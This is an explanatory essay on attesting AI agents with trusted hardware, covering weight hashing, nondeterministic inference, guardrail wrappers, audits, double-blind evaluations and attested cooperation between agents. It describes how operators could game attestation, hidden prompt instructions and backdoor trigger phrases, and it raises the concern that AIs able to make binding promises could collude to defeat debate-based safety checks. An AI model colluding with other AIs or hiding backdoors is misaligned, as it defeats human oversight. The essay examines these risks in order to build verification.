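The weights are large but practical to hash. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second can process in 70 seconds. If Bob rounds each weight to one byte to save memory, the file shrinks to 70 gigabytes and has an unrelated hash. The rounded model will usually give similar answers, but not always, so Alice can't ignore the difference.

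The parts also last for very different lengths of time. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a model's identity as stable until someone retrains it, while an agent's configuration may last for one session or one task. The paper counts two deployments of the same weights as the same model even if they behave differently. Bob can add "never send Alice anything" to the system prompt without touching the weights, so Alice learns very little from a hash of the weights alone. A hash of the prompt would reveal that change, but not a similar instruction hidden in an email the agent reads later.

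Tools are harder to measure. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes agents that call outside services, run code, query databases and hand subtasks to other agents. If a tool runs on someone else's server, Bob's machine holds only its address. An enclave can prove that it fetched data from that address, but this doesn't make the data true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather website, where the proof shows that a report of rain in New York came from the site but not that the report is correct. Every agent that takes over a subtask would also need its own quote, and Kurtz and Krawiecka find that the parties rarely verify these relationships cryptographically.

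An agent's memory changes so often that nobody could list its acceptable hashes in advance. Bob's machine could record each new entry in a register and a log, as measured boot does with programs, but the log may contain details of other customers' business. Bob could instead start a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory for this one decision and give it only documents that Alice has seen. Alice could then check the measurement, but the agent would have no record of whether she kept her side of the last bargain.

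### Why the same prompt can give two answers

Even if every hash matches, the agent may not give the same answer twice. A language model gives a score to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so one would expect the same text every time.

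In practice the text can still vary, because computers round numbers as they add them. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. It adds the same five numbers in two different orders:

```
large number first:   (((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100
small numbers first:  (((0.4 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4) + 100  =  102
```

In the first line, rounding removes every 0.4. In the second, the 0.4s add up to 1.6 before the 100 is added. If this sum is the score for "share" and the score for "withhold" is 101, the order of addition determines whether Alice gets her report.

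*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May, lists several reasons why nobody can always reproduce a model's output exactly. One is that graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and how they split them can depend on how many requests the server is handling. Another customer's traffic can therefore affect Bob's agent. The summary also mentions expert routing. Many large models contain small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If the popular experts are busy, or a rounding error changes a close score, a token may go to a different expert.

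Real chips keep more than three digits, so a rounding error matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. But an agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it decides, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, there is about a 39 per cent chance that it changes at least one in a text of 5,000 tokens. The text after that token can then differ too.

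Bob can exploit this variation. Suppose his agent shares the report 90 per cent of the time. He runs it until it decides to withhold, which takes ten runs on average, and shows Alice the quote from the last run, in which every hash is correct. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy an agent and run many instances at once, so Bob can do these runs in parallel.

To prevent this, Alice and Bob could choose the random numbers together. Each picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal their numbers, and a hash of the two becomes the seed from which the software derives all its random draws. Neither can pick a convenient seed, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's. This works only if the inference software always gives the same output for the same seed. Otherwise Bob can keep the agreed seed and rerun the agent on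 a busier server until a small change in a close score changes the output. An agent meant for attestation would therefore need software that adds numbers in a fixed order whatever else the server is doing. Engineers can write such software, but it usually runs more slowly.

### Which model answered?

Many agents contain no model. They send text to a company's server and act on the reply. A quote from Bob's machine can show where such an agent sent its question, but Alice still has to find out what answered it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes three ways the provider could prove this to her.

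The provider can run the model in a TEE and send a quote that covers the weights. A design paper from Anthropic describes two ways to include the specialised chips that do most of the computation. The chips can have their own protection, or the system can connect them to an enclave on an ordinary processor. According to the workshop summary, the current technology typically isn't practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. The technology is also vulnerable to the forged GPU attestations and other hardware attacks described earlier.

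The provider could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that the declared weights produced the answer, so Alice wouldn't have to trust any chip maker. But producing such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights and expects that to change only in the medium or long term. The workshop summary, published a month later, reports that researchers have been reducing this extra computation for two years and that real-time proofs for the largest models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Neither source suggests that Alice could rely on such a proof now.

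The third way is recomputation, in which an auditor reruns a sample of logged inputs with the declared weights, much as rivals could recheck each other's decisions. Rounding is a problem here too, because honest providers will fail if the auditor demands identical text. But tolerating small differences may let through a provider that has quietly rounded its weights to save money. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype meant to overcome this problem.

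Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of weights. It set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for the first phase of this project and a second security project, and later moved it to 30 September. On 19 October, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from particular weights. During this work, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. It now prefers the term "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to protect the stream of tokens and "provable" suggested too narrow an approach.

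This is apparently the furthest any laboratory has publicly gone with a model in daily use. But the evidence is the company's own short statement, which gives no design, error rate or outside test. The checks also serve Anthropic rather than Alice, by helping it notice if an insider or attacker tampers with its models. For Alice to benefit, the provider would have to sign each answer together with its prompt, in a way she could check herself.

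### A public wrapper around a private agent

Bob may not want to show anyone his system prompt, which could contain years of business experience. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, therefore leave the agent itself unmeasured and measure only a guardrail, a program that checks what the agent does or writes. Their system works like this:

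1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in an enclave. The measurement covers both.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent as secret data. The measurement doesn't cover it.
3. A user sends a message. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail.
4. The wrapper requests a quote that contains the measurement and a hash of the message and the answer.
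5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public source code, recomputes the second hash from the conversation, and compares both with the quote.

This resembles the "protocol watcher" that Haldar and colleagues tested on a file-sharing network in 2004. Bob can rewrite his agent every day without changing the measurement.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon, not a chip maker, measures the code and protects the signing keys here. If Alice trusts Amazon, she has less reason to worry about Bob opening the server, since Amazon has it. They timed two guardrails, one that looks for harmful content and one that checks facts on the web:

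| Step | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content check (Llama Guard 3)** | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| **Agent's reply in the content test** | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| **Fact check (Loki)** | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| **Agent's reply in the fact test** | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The times varied a lot from one reply to the next, so the percentages are rough. Producing a quote took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The price rose much more than the delay. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour because the whole system has to fit in memory. Without the enclave, an ordinary machine at $0.0104 an hour would have been enough.

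They also tested whether the user's check would catch tampering. It did in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered byte in the quote and all 100 with an altered answer. Any working hash and signature should give this result, so the trials confirm little more than that the software has no obvious mistakes.

Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test against it in private until something harmful gets through. Their example is a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may also be able to switch the guardrail off. They suggest that the wrapper should accept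 only text from the developer, such as a prompt, and no executable code.

Jin and colleagues mention a further gap more briefly. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 each ran on an outside server. The quote shows that the wrapper sent the text to a particular service for checking. It doesn't show that the service ran Llama Guard 3, which makes nearly all of this guardrail's judgements. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the service.

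A wrapper gives much better evidence when ordinary code can apply the rule without a model, as with "never pay more than 100 euros" or "send Alice every report that carries her company's name". Alice could read such a rule in the source code and wouldn't need to know anything about the agent behind it, as long as the agent had no other way to act.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) takes the opposite approach and describes a system that checks the agent's own parts. The system is for companies whose agents send each other requests. Each company runs its own certificate authority, which writes the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt into an agent's identity token. With each request, the agent sends a signed report of what it is running now. The receiving company compares the report with the token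 before its own agent acts.

Nguyen and Husain tested the idea in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, five AI models playing the agents, five variations of each attack and three runs of each variation. Other AI models judged the outcomes. Three of the attacks changed something inside the agent:

| What the attacker changes | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
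| **The model** | 0% | 100% |
| **A tool** | 81% | 100% |
| **The system prompt** | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, an attack on the prompt failed only if the model refused to follow the new instructions, and some models refused instructions that others carried out. Turning on all of the system's protections, including certificates and limits on what each agent may do, raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 per cent. The checks added about 174 microseconds to each request.

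The three perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the simulation ran in a single process and its checks were simple comparisons within that process, not signed reports from separate machines. Software that compares a changed prompt with the original will always find a difference. The simulation left out the hard part, which is getting an honest report from a machine that someone else controls. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this, noting that a signature would have added nothing because no untrusted party produced the measurement. The tool check compared module and function names, so a tool with new code under its old names might well have passed. Agents that a request reached after the first agent weren't checked again. These checks also don't cover instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads.

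With signed hardware reports, Alice's company would notice if an attacker broke into Bob's company and swapped the model, because the model would no longer match what Bob approved. But Bob's own authority writes the list of approved parts, so he could still approve a prompt that tells the agent to withhold reports, just as he could sign a program that always defects. To guard against this, Alice would have to set the expected values herself or get them from someone she trusts.

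### An auditor who reads the secret parts

That person could be an auditor, Carol. Bob shows the code, the weights and the prompt only to her. Carol compiles the program, hashes all the parts and examines them. She then signs a statement that an agent with these hashes shares its reports as agreed. Alice compares the hashes in Carol's statement with those in Bob's quote. She never sees the secret parts, but she will notice if Bob changes them after the audit.

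Allen and colleagues describe a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a "(correctly constructed)" program does what it is told. Carol has to vouch that the program is correctly constructed. Alice has to trust that Carol hashed the same files she examined and has no reason to favour Bob, who may well be paying her. She also has to trust Carol to keep Bob's secrets and to withdraw her verdict if a flaw turns up later. Most of all, she has to trust that Carol was able to judge the files she examined.

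This last requirement is especially hard to meet for an AI model, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read source code. Carol mostly has to rely on testing, and random tests can miss a deliberately hidden trap, as they can in ordinary code. For example, Bob could have trained the model to withhold reports whenever a message contains a particular phrase.

Alice doesn't have to trust Carol to report the test results accurately if the tests run in a TEE, as in the "attestable audit" that Bicakci summarises. The quote then ties the results to the model and the tests that produced them, so Carol can't invent a good score. Alice still depends on Carol to choose good tests. Each change to the model also requires a new audit. Jin and colleagues say an advantage of their own system is that developers can adopt a well-tested guardrail without a new audit.

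Bicakci's own proposal shows how the method could work for a single decision. A public agency uses a language model to help score applications for research grants. It wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret, because applicants would otherwise write for the machine. For each application, a TEE would sign a record with four main items:

- a hash of the file that the applicant submitted
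- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- a measurement of the model and the scoring rules
- the model's output.

An appeal board could then confirm that the agency used the approved model and rules and didn't alter the scores afterwards. The cleaning, which removes hidden instructions such as white text on a white page, takes place outside the TEE. The first two hashes let an auditor who has the original file repeat the cleaning and check whether the result matches. Bicakci states that none of this certifies that the model made a good decision.

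In Alice and Bob's case, Carol should sign separate hashes for the weights, the software and the prompt. If she signed one hash for the whole agent, her verdict would no longer apply once the agent stored its first memory, because the hash would change.

### Tests with two sets of secrets

Audits of this kind are harder when the auditor has secrets too. A government institute that tests whether a model knows how to make biological weapons doesn't want to reveal its questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested a solution with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side published an imitation of its secret data. A researcher wrote the test program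 using the imitations, and both sides read and approved it. They then checked the enclave's attestation and sent the enclave their real data, encrypted. The enclave ran the approved program, delivered the result and shut down.

GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the secret test data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The machines ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues left several problems for later, including how to hide the model's architecture and how to stop a large cluster of chips from leaking information through its timing.

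Harack's claim in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that the approach "could be applied at scale today" was too optimistic. The demonstration hadn't protected any real secrets, and a month later the AViD workshop's summary described confidential computing as typically unsuitable for the largest models. Harack does warn that the technology probably couldn't withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China. For secrets that important, he suggests a heavily guarded data centre that both sides oversee.

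The first test with real confidential material took place in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial had not achieved its central goal because neither side had used any. In the 2026 test, the evaluation organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with unpublished prompts of its own. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

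This is the strongest practical result so far. Two organisations agreed on a program, checked that an enclave was running it and trusted it with information they wouldn't show each other. However, the enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so Google physically controlled the machines even though it wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Google was in the same position as Bob with a server in his office, though it would have far more to lose if caught cheating. The test also covered only a fixed model answering a fixed list of prompts. An agent with a memory and outside tools would be much harder to measure.

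### Plans by public bodies

NIST plans to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the owner's data. It expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a more ambitious plan. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a programme to help AI agents make and keep agreements without an intermediary. The February 2026 version accompanied the first call for proposals, so it contains goals but no results. ARIA intends to fund open-source tools and basic research, and to run an "Arena" in which agents compete for prizes worth millions of pounds. The agents will score points for completing tasks and respecting their users' security rules, while opposing teams try to make them break those rules.

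Two of the abilities ARIA wants to study are closely related to program equilibrium. The first is white-box access, in which an agent can read another agent's code and simulate what it would do. The second is credible commitment, in which an agent binds itself to a future action in a way others can verify, for example by provably erasing part of its memory or limiting what it can do. ARIA thinks secure hardware is ready for agreements with little at stake. For important agreements, it prefers cryptographic proofs when the task is small enough or the users can accept the delay.

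ARIA also believes that work on coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Work on measurement can, since a machine can hash a badly behaved agent as easily as a good one. But the hash would only identify the agent. To benefit from white-box access, Alice would have to predict the agent's choices from its weights, and so far she can do that only by running it.

The plan also lists the danger that agents that understand cryptography might use it to collude against people. Game theory was one of the programme's main research areas in the first version, from November 2025. The February version moved it to an appendix, but ARIA still wants researchers to find out when credible commitments provably let agents reach outcomes they couldn't reach otherwise.

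## Could two AI agents use attestation to cooperate?

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI agent that can pay money into a joint project. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma: 3 points each if both pay and 1 each if neither does, but 5 for an agent that keeps its money while the other pays and gets 0. The agents will meet only once. They could try to get 3 points each by running CliqueBot in enclaves:

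1. Alice and Bob compile the same short program from public source code, and each starts it in an enclave.
2. The enclaves carry out the handshake described earlier, which gives them an encrypted connection tied to both quotes.
3. Each enclave compares the other's measurement with its own and tells the other whether it accepts.
4. If both accept, each enclave returns "cooperate". Otherwise it returns "defect".

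The program uses only the two measurements and the partner's answer, so identical copies reach the same decision. The AI agents' weights, prompts and memories don't have to match or even be measured, which avoids the difficulties of measuring a whole agent.

Several recent designs cover steps 2 and 3. In *InterSAGE* (2026), two agents challenge each other before they interact, either directly or through an intermediary. CrossGuard, by Otsuka and colleagues, lets enclaves on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP attest to each other, so Alice and Bob don't have to use the same brand of processor. These designs establish an agent's identity or what code it runs, but they don't make the agent pay.

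### The program that acts

Bob's enclave can run CliqueBot correctly and return "cooperate", and his agent can then ignore the answer and keep the money. The quote is genuine and correctly identifies the program running in the enclave, but that program doesn't control the money.

Nisan Stiennon raises this objection in a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about cooperation between advanced AIs. His example uses DUPOC, a program that cooperates if and only if its partner does. An AI presents DUPOC as its own source code and then defects. Everything the partner proved about DUPOC was true, but the partner also needed proof that the AI and DUPOC were the same agent. Stiennon thinks a combination of measures could provide this proof, including enclaves, secure boot and audits of chip factories.

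A more modest repair is to give the attested program sole control of the money:

1. When Bob's enclave starts, the program creates a private key that never leaves the enclave.
2. Bob moves his stake to an account on a public ledger that only this key can spend from.
3. The enclave includes a hash of the account's address in its quote, which shows Alice that the program she has checked controls this account.
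4. Alice confirms on the ledger that the stake is there and that no second key can spend it. Bob checks her account in the same way.
5. If the programs match, both enclaves sign a single transaction, which makes both payments or neither.

Once Bob's enclave has agreed to pay, his agent can no longer keep the money. If Bob switches off the server before it signs, Alice's money doesn't move either. The accounts also need a date after which each owner gets their stake back, because otherwise a broken processor would lock the money away permanently.

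The same method works for anything that a key controls, such as access to a database or the ability to decrypt a file.

### Code running elsewhere

This repair doesn't help if cooperating means refraining from something that requires no key. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that neither will search the other's network for weaknesses. Bob's enclave can attest to a program that never does so, while a second program searches Alice's network from another server. A quote can't rule this out, because it only shows what code is running in the enclave.

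Alice could try to use up Bob's spare computing power. If his machines can do 100 units of work an hour and the agreed program needs 10, she can demand solutions to puzzles that take up the other 90. For example, she could ask for inputs whose hashes start with many zeros, which are slow to find but quick to check. But if Bob has found a way to solve the puzzles with half the work, he has 45 units left without Alice noticing. He may also own machines that she doesn't know about. Even if he is honest, the puzzles waste most of his electricity, so this method could suit a short negotiation at most.

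### When does it pay to take part?

Even when the program controls everything at stake, Alice has to consider two risks. Let f be the chance that a proof which passes her checks is forged, and m the chance that a genuine partner runs a different version of the program. A forger copies the expected hash, so a forged proof always matches, and Alice pays and gets 0. If the partner is genuine but the versions differ, both keep their money and get 1. If they match, both get 3. On average, Alice gets

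```
f × 0 + (1 − f) × [m × 1 + (1 − m) × 3]  =  (1 − f)(3 − 2m)
```

She would get 1 without the protocol, so taking part pays if (1 − f)(3 − 2m) is more than 1. The table shows the highest f at which she still breaks even. In the last column, a cheated agent loses 100 points instead of getting 0:

| Chance of a version mismatch (m) | Highest f if a cheated agent gets 0 | Highest f if a cheated agent loses 100 |
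|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 67% | 1.9% |
| **20%** | 62% | 1.6% |
| **50%** | 50% | 1.0% |
| **90%** | 17% | 0.2% |

A mismatch rate of around 20 per cent is realistic, since the partner in the earlier example who installs each monthly patch a week late is mismatched 23 per cent of the time. The loss from being cheated matters far more than the mismatch rate. If a cheated agent gets nothing, Alice can take part even when more than half of her potential partners are forgers, but if it loses 100 points, 2 forgers in 100 are enough to keep her out.

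Multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand doesn't change these percentages, but it gives Bob more reason to forge. He gets 5 points instead of 3 by cheating an honest partner, a gain of 2. If a point is worth $10, he gains $20 per meeting and recovers the $1,000 cost of building equipment like that in TEE.fail after 50 meetings. If a point is worth $1,000, he recovers twice that cost in the first meeting. With $20,000 of labour added, he would need 1,050 meetings at $10 a point.

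Each victim also notices the loss and can refuse to deal with Bob again, so 50 meetings probably require 50 different victims who haven't warned each other. Bob could easily find them on a large, anonymous network, but not among a dozen firms that know one another. So f depends on the hardware, the stakes and who is allowed to take part. Attestation between machines that their owners control is best suited to deals where a cheated party loses little.

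### Building a successor together

The cryptographer Wei Dai has suggested a way for two AIs to cooperate without either having to prove what code it is already running. In "secure joint construction", they agree on the design of a new AI and build it while both watch. They then transfer all their resources to it and shut down. Wei Dai argues that two AIs would need the same technology to prove their source code to each other, because each would have to rebuild itself from scratch while the other watched.

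He also described a simple game that captures the idea. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. A player can then transfer its resources to its machine, which from then on makes the player's moves. Alice and Bob both send a program like this:

```
if every player has transferred its resources to me: cooperate for all of them
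otherwise: defect for those that have
```

If both transfer their resources, each gets 3. If only Alice does, the machine defects for her, as she would have done herself, so she can safely go first. Bob then gets at most 1, so he gains nothing by holding back. Stiennon's objection doesn't apply here, because once Bob has transferred his resources, he has none left to act differently with. But the programs still have to match exactly. If Bob's program has an extra space, the service builds two machines, and both defect.

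Wei Dai acknowledges that he is simply assuming the necessary technology would exist. Both sides would have to check every chip and tool used to build the new AI. Defenders of the idea reply that this is easier at a site neither side controls than in a rival's data centre.

Bob might also transfer most of his resources and secretly keep a second AI elsewhere. Neither the new AI nor a quote could rule this out. If Alice and Bob are far apart, each may need a copy of the successor nearby, along with some way to keep the copies from diverging. They also have to agree on how much weight the successor gives to each side's goals. Supporters of a joint successor point out that people and states often found joint organisations and give them resources, but states that join the United Nations keep their armies.

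I think the second AI is the most serious of these problems, since better engineering of the successor wouldn't solve it.

### A mediator that both sides can read

Alice and Bob could instead build only a small program together and let it carry out this one deal. Game theorists call such a program a mediator. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, describe a third party to which players can delegate their decision, and which acts according to who else has delegated. Everyone knows its full plan in advance. For Alice and Bob, the plan could be:

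```
if both have delegated: cooperate for both
if only one has delegated: defect for that one
```

The payoffs are then:

| | Bob delegates | Bob defects himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice delegates** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice defects herself** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives Alice less than defecting does, and it gives her more if Bob delegates too. The two AI agents can run completely different code and install patches at any time. Only the mediator's code has to match a known hash, and both sides can read its source beforehand. They give the mediator the keys to their stakes, so it can make the payments itself.

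Tewolde and colleagues assume that players can trust the mediator. Attestation could justify that trust if the mediator ran on a neutral host's machine, so that neither player could forge its quote.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, apply the same idea to selling an invention. A buyer can't judge an invention without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Their example is the clockmaker John Harrison, who waited some forty years for his full reward after he had revealed his marine chronometer. In their design, AI agents negotiate for both sides inside a TEE:

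1. The inventor gives her agent the details of the invention, and the buyer gives his agent a budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either leaves, it deletes everything.

Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn $200,000 from it alone. A deal creates $800,000 of extra value. The model divides this equally, so the buyer pays $600,000 and gains $400,000. Without the TEE, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn only the $200,000.

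Stephenson and colleagues chose a TEE over a zero-knowledge proof partly because a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift could pay for an elephant after receiving a valid proof that the item lifts 10,000 pounds.

The model also allows for mistakes by the agents. The inventor's agent refuses offers that are too low, and the budget limits the buyer's loss from offers that are too high. With the division above, the buyer loses money on average once errors can exceed 40 per cent of the value of the best possible invention without a budget limit, or 60 per cent with one. But the model assumes that errors are random and average out to zero, which would not hold if a sales agent could talk the buyer's agent into spending its whole budget every time.

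Stephenson and colleagues estimate that five cloud providers could together protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume that any three could steal it by combining their shares of the key, that there is a 4.4 per cent chance someone would notice, and that each of the three would lose business worth $7.5 billion if someone did. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends mostly on the size of that loss. If Bob runs the only machine, has a 0.5 per cent chance of being caught and would lose $10,000 if he were, the same formula gives a safe limit of about $50.

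### Two secure processors or one

Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, worked out what two parties can do if their secure processors are perfect. They set a strict standard, under which a protocol has to stay secure whatever other programs use the same processors at the same time. Their main results are:

| Task | Both parties have a secure processor | Only one party has one |
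|---|---|---|
| **Compute any function of two secret inputs** | Possible | Impossible without extra trusted set-up |
| **Make sure that both get the result, or neither** | Possible if both processors have trusted clocks | Impossible in general |
| **Toss a fair coin** | Possible if both processors have trusted clocks | Possible with a trusted clock and extra set-up |

The first row holds because the manufacturer's key backs attestations everywhere, not only in this deal. That makes even a perfect processor different from a trusted third party that computes for both sides. If only Alice has a secure processor, Bob can show her attestation to outsiders as evidence that someone with such a processor took part. If both have one and attestations don't identify the chip, his evidence is worthless because he could have produced it himself. The extra set-up, a public reference value with a special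 key for each party, lets several clients share one server's processor and still deny having taken part.

This conflicts with the best defence against forgery. To know that a processor is in safe custody, Alice must be able to identify it, but Pass and colleagues note that their protocol for two processors would not be secure if attestations identified the chip. Alice and Bob may therefore have to choose between checking whose machine they are dealing with and being able to deny the deal later. Two companies with an ordinary contract would presumably give up deniability.

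The second row concerns a party that takes the result and disconnects before the other gets it. With two clocks, each enclave collects both inputs and computes the result, but keeps it from its owner. Each is initially set to release the result much later, for example after 1,024 rounds, and halves its waiting time whenever it receives a message from the other. If Bob cuts the connection when his enclave is due to release the result in round 64, Alice's enclave will release it by round 128. Bob can make Alice wait up to twice as long as he does, but he can't stop her from getting the result.

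Two agents need only one clock between them to toss a coin. Alice's enclave tosses the coin, sends the result to Bob in one round and shows it to Alice in the next. Alice can block the message to Bob, but only before she knows the result. If Bob receives nothing, he tosses a coin himself.

Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing processor meets their assumptions. If an owner can extract the signing key, the guarantees in the table no longer hold.

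### Neural networks and short programs

Some theorists hope for much more than a short program in an enclave. *Proof of Collusion* imagines AIs that analyse their own neural networks and prove that they will keep a promise. These proofs would be enormous, so the AIs would compress them so that a partner needs to check only a few random bits, and use zero-knowledge methods to keep everything else secret. Two AIs with different designs and goals could then cooperate. The essay describes itself as a collection of ideas that its author hasn't fully thought through.

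Marcellino objects that an AI's "source code" will probably be a neural network that formal methods can't handle, so it is not at all clear that such proofs are feasible. Someone replied that superintelligent systems may no longer be neural networks, which is possible but doesn't help anyone now. According to a response quoted in *Proof of Collusion*, verifying neural networks will probably be extremely hard, and if people could do it at scale, AI safety would become much easier anyway. The essay also mentions that an AI could plant a back door in its own network that no partner could find with any realistic amount of computing.

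Even if such a proof succeeded, Stiennon's objection would still apply. Allen and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that some code is safe without showing that the agent is running it. They suggest replacing an auditor like Carol with a language model in a TEE. The model would inspect an agent's private code and issue a score tied to the code's hash, but the score would still be one model's opinion of another agent.

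Marcellino's objection is convincing for agents that want to attest to their own networks, but much weaker against CliqueBot or a mediator, which are ordinary programs a few lines long. With either one, the network decides only whether to hand over its stake, and its partner doesn't have to predict what the network later does with other resources.

Language models can also write the short programs themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models submit programs that could read each other's code. Some of the programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. In principle, an enclave could run such a program and hold the stake, so a partner would need to examine only the program, not the model that wrote it.

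### What language models do with a mediator

Agents will benefit from a mediator only if they choose to use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation published evidence on this in 2026. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, summarises the CoopEval experiments, in which six language models played five games against one another and made more than 50,000 decisions. The scores below are averages over four of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A score of 0 means the result when everyone defects, and 1 means the cooperative result:

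| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, long version** | The partner's past games, and those of its former partners | 0.227 |
| **Reputation, short version** | The partner's own recent games | 0.321 |
| **Repetition** | More rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| **Mediation** | A third party that can decide for the players | 0.695 |
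| **Contracts** | Payments that depend on what each player does | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, recent models defected consistently in one-shot games. Contracts and mediation worked best, perhaps because they are easy to understand. With a mediator, a model only has to decide whether to delegate, while a reputation system requires it to interpret a long history. Tewolde warns that the experiments compare particular versions of each mechanism. The success of mediation may depend on how the models proposed and voted on mediators.

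These results are encouraging for attested mediators, and contracts could run on the same hardware or on a blockchain. But the players couldn't tamper with the mediator, so the experiments don't show what happens when trust depends on a quote. Under competitive pressure, where models that earned more became more common in the population, the score for mediation rose to 1.000. If players could forge the mediator's quote, the same pressure would favour a player that did so and got 5 points instead of 3.

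A matching hash might also encourage language models to cooperate without a mediator. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100. Many reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. If a model thinks its partner will copy its choice with probability s and otherwise defect, it expects 3s points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when s is more than one third.

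Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of reported similarity, because it tended to treat its partner as a separate player whose choice it couldn't influence. Two exact copies of it could therefore verify that they were identical and still both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its highest rate of cooperation, 70 per cent, when the reported similarity was 80 per cent, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

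The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were pure noise, and some models cooperated after hearing only that a score existed but was unavailable. A cheating agent could therefore claim to be similar. An attested hash would be much better evidence, but only that the other agent is an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy needs the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Few agents with different owners would meet that condition.

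Better tools for cooperation can also do harm. Some safety methods have AIs debate and expose each other's mistakes. *Proof of Collusion* raises the concern that AIs that can make binding promises could secretly agree not to expose them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research on agents that can pay to simulate each other. Simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible.

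### Has anyone demonstrated it?

Two searches of research preprints found no working demonstration of AI agents that cooperated because each had used attestation to verify the other's decision code. The searches didn't cover news reports or company websites, so such a demonstration may exist.

The closest working system seems to be Omega, which *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes as one of the more complete models of its kind. Omega measures agents, models and tools before they can influence a task. Each agent's messages carry an attested identity that covers its full software configuration, and other agents can check this identity before letting the agent join a shared task. This is close to steps 2 and 3 of the protocol at the start of this section, but Omega doesn't test whether agents with opposing interests will cooperate once they have joined.

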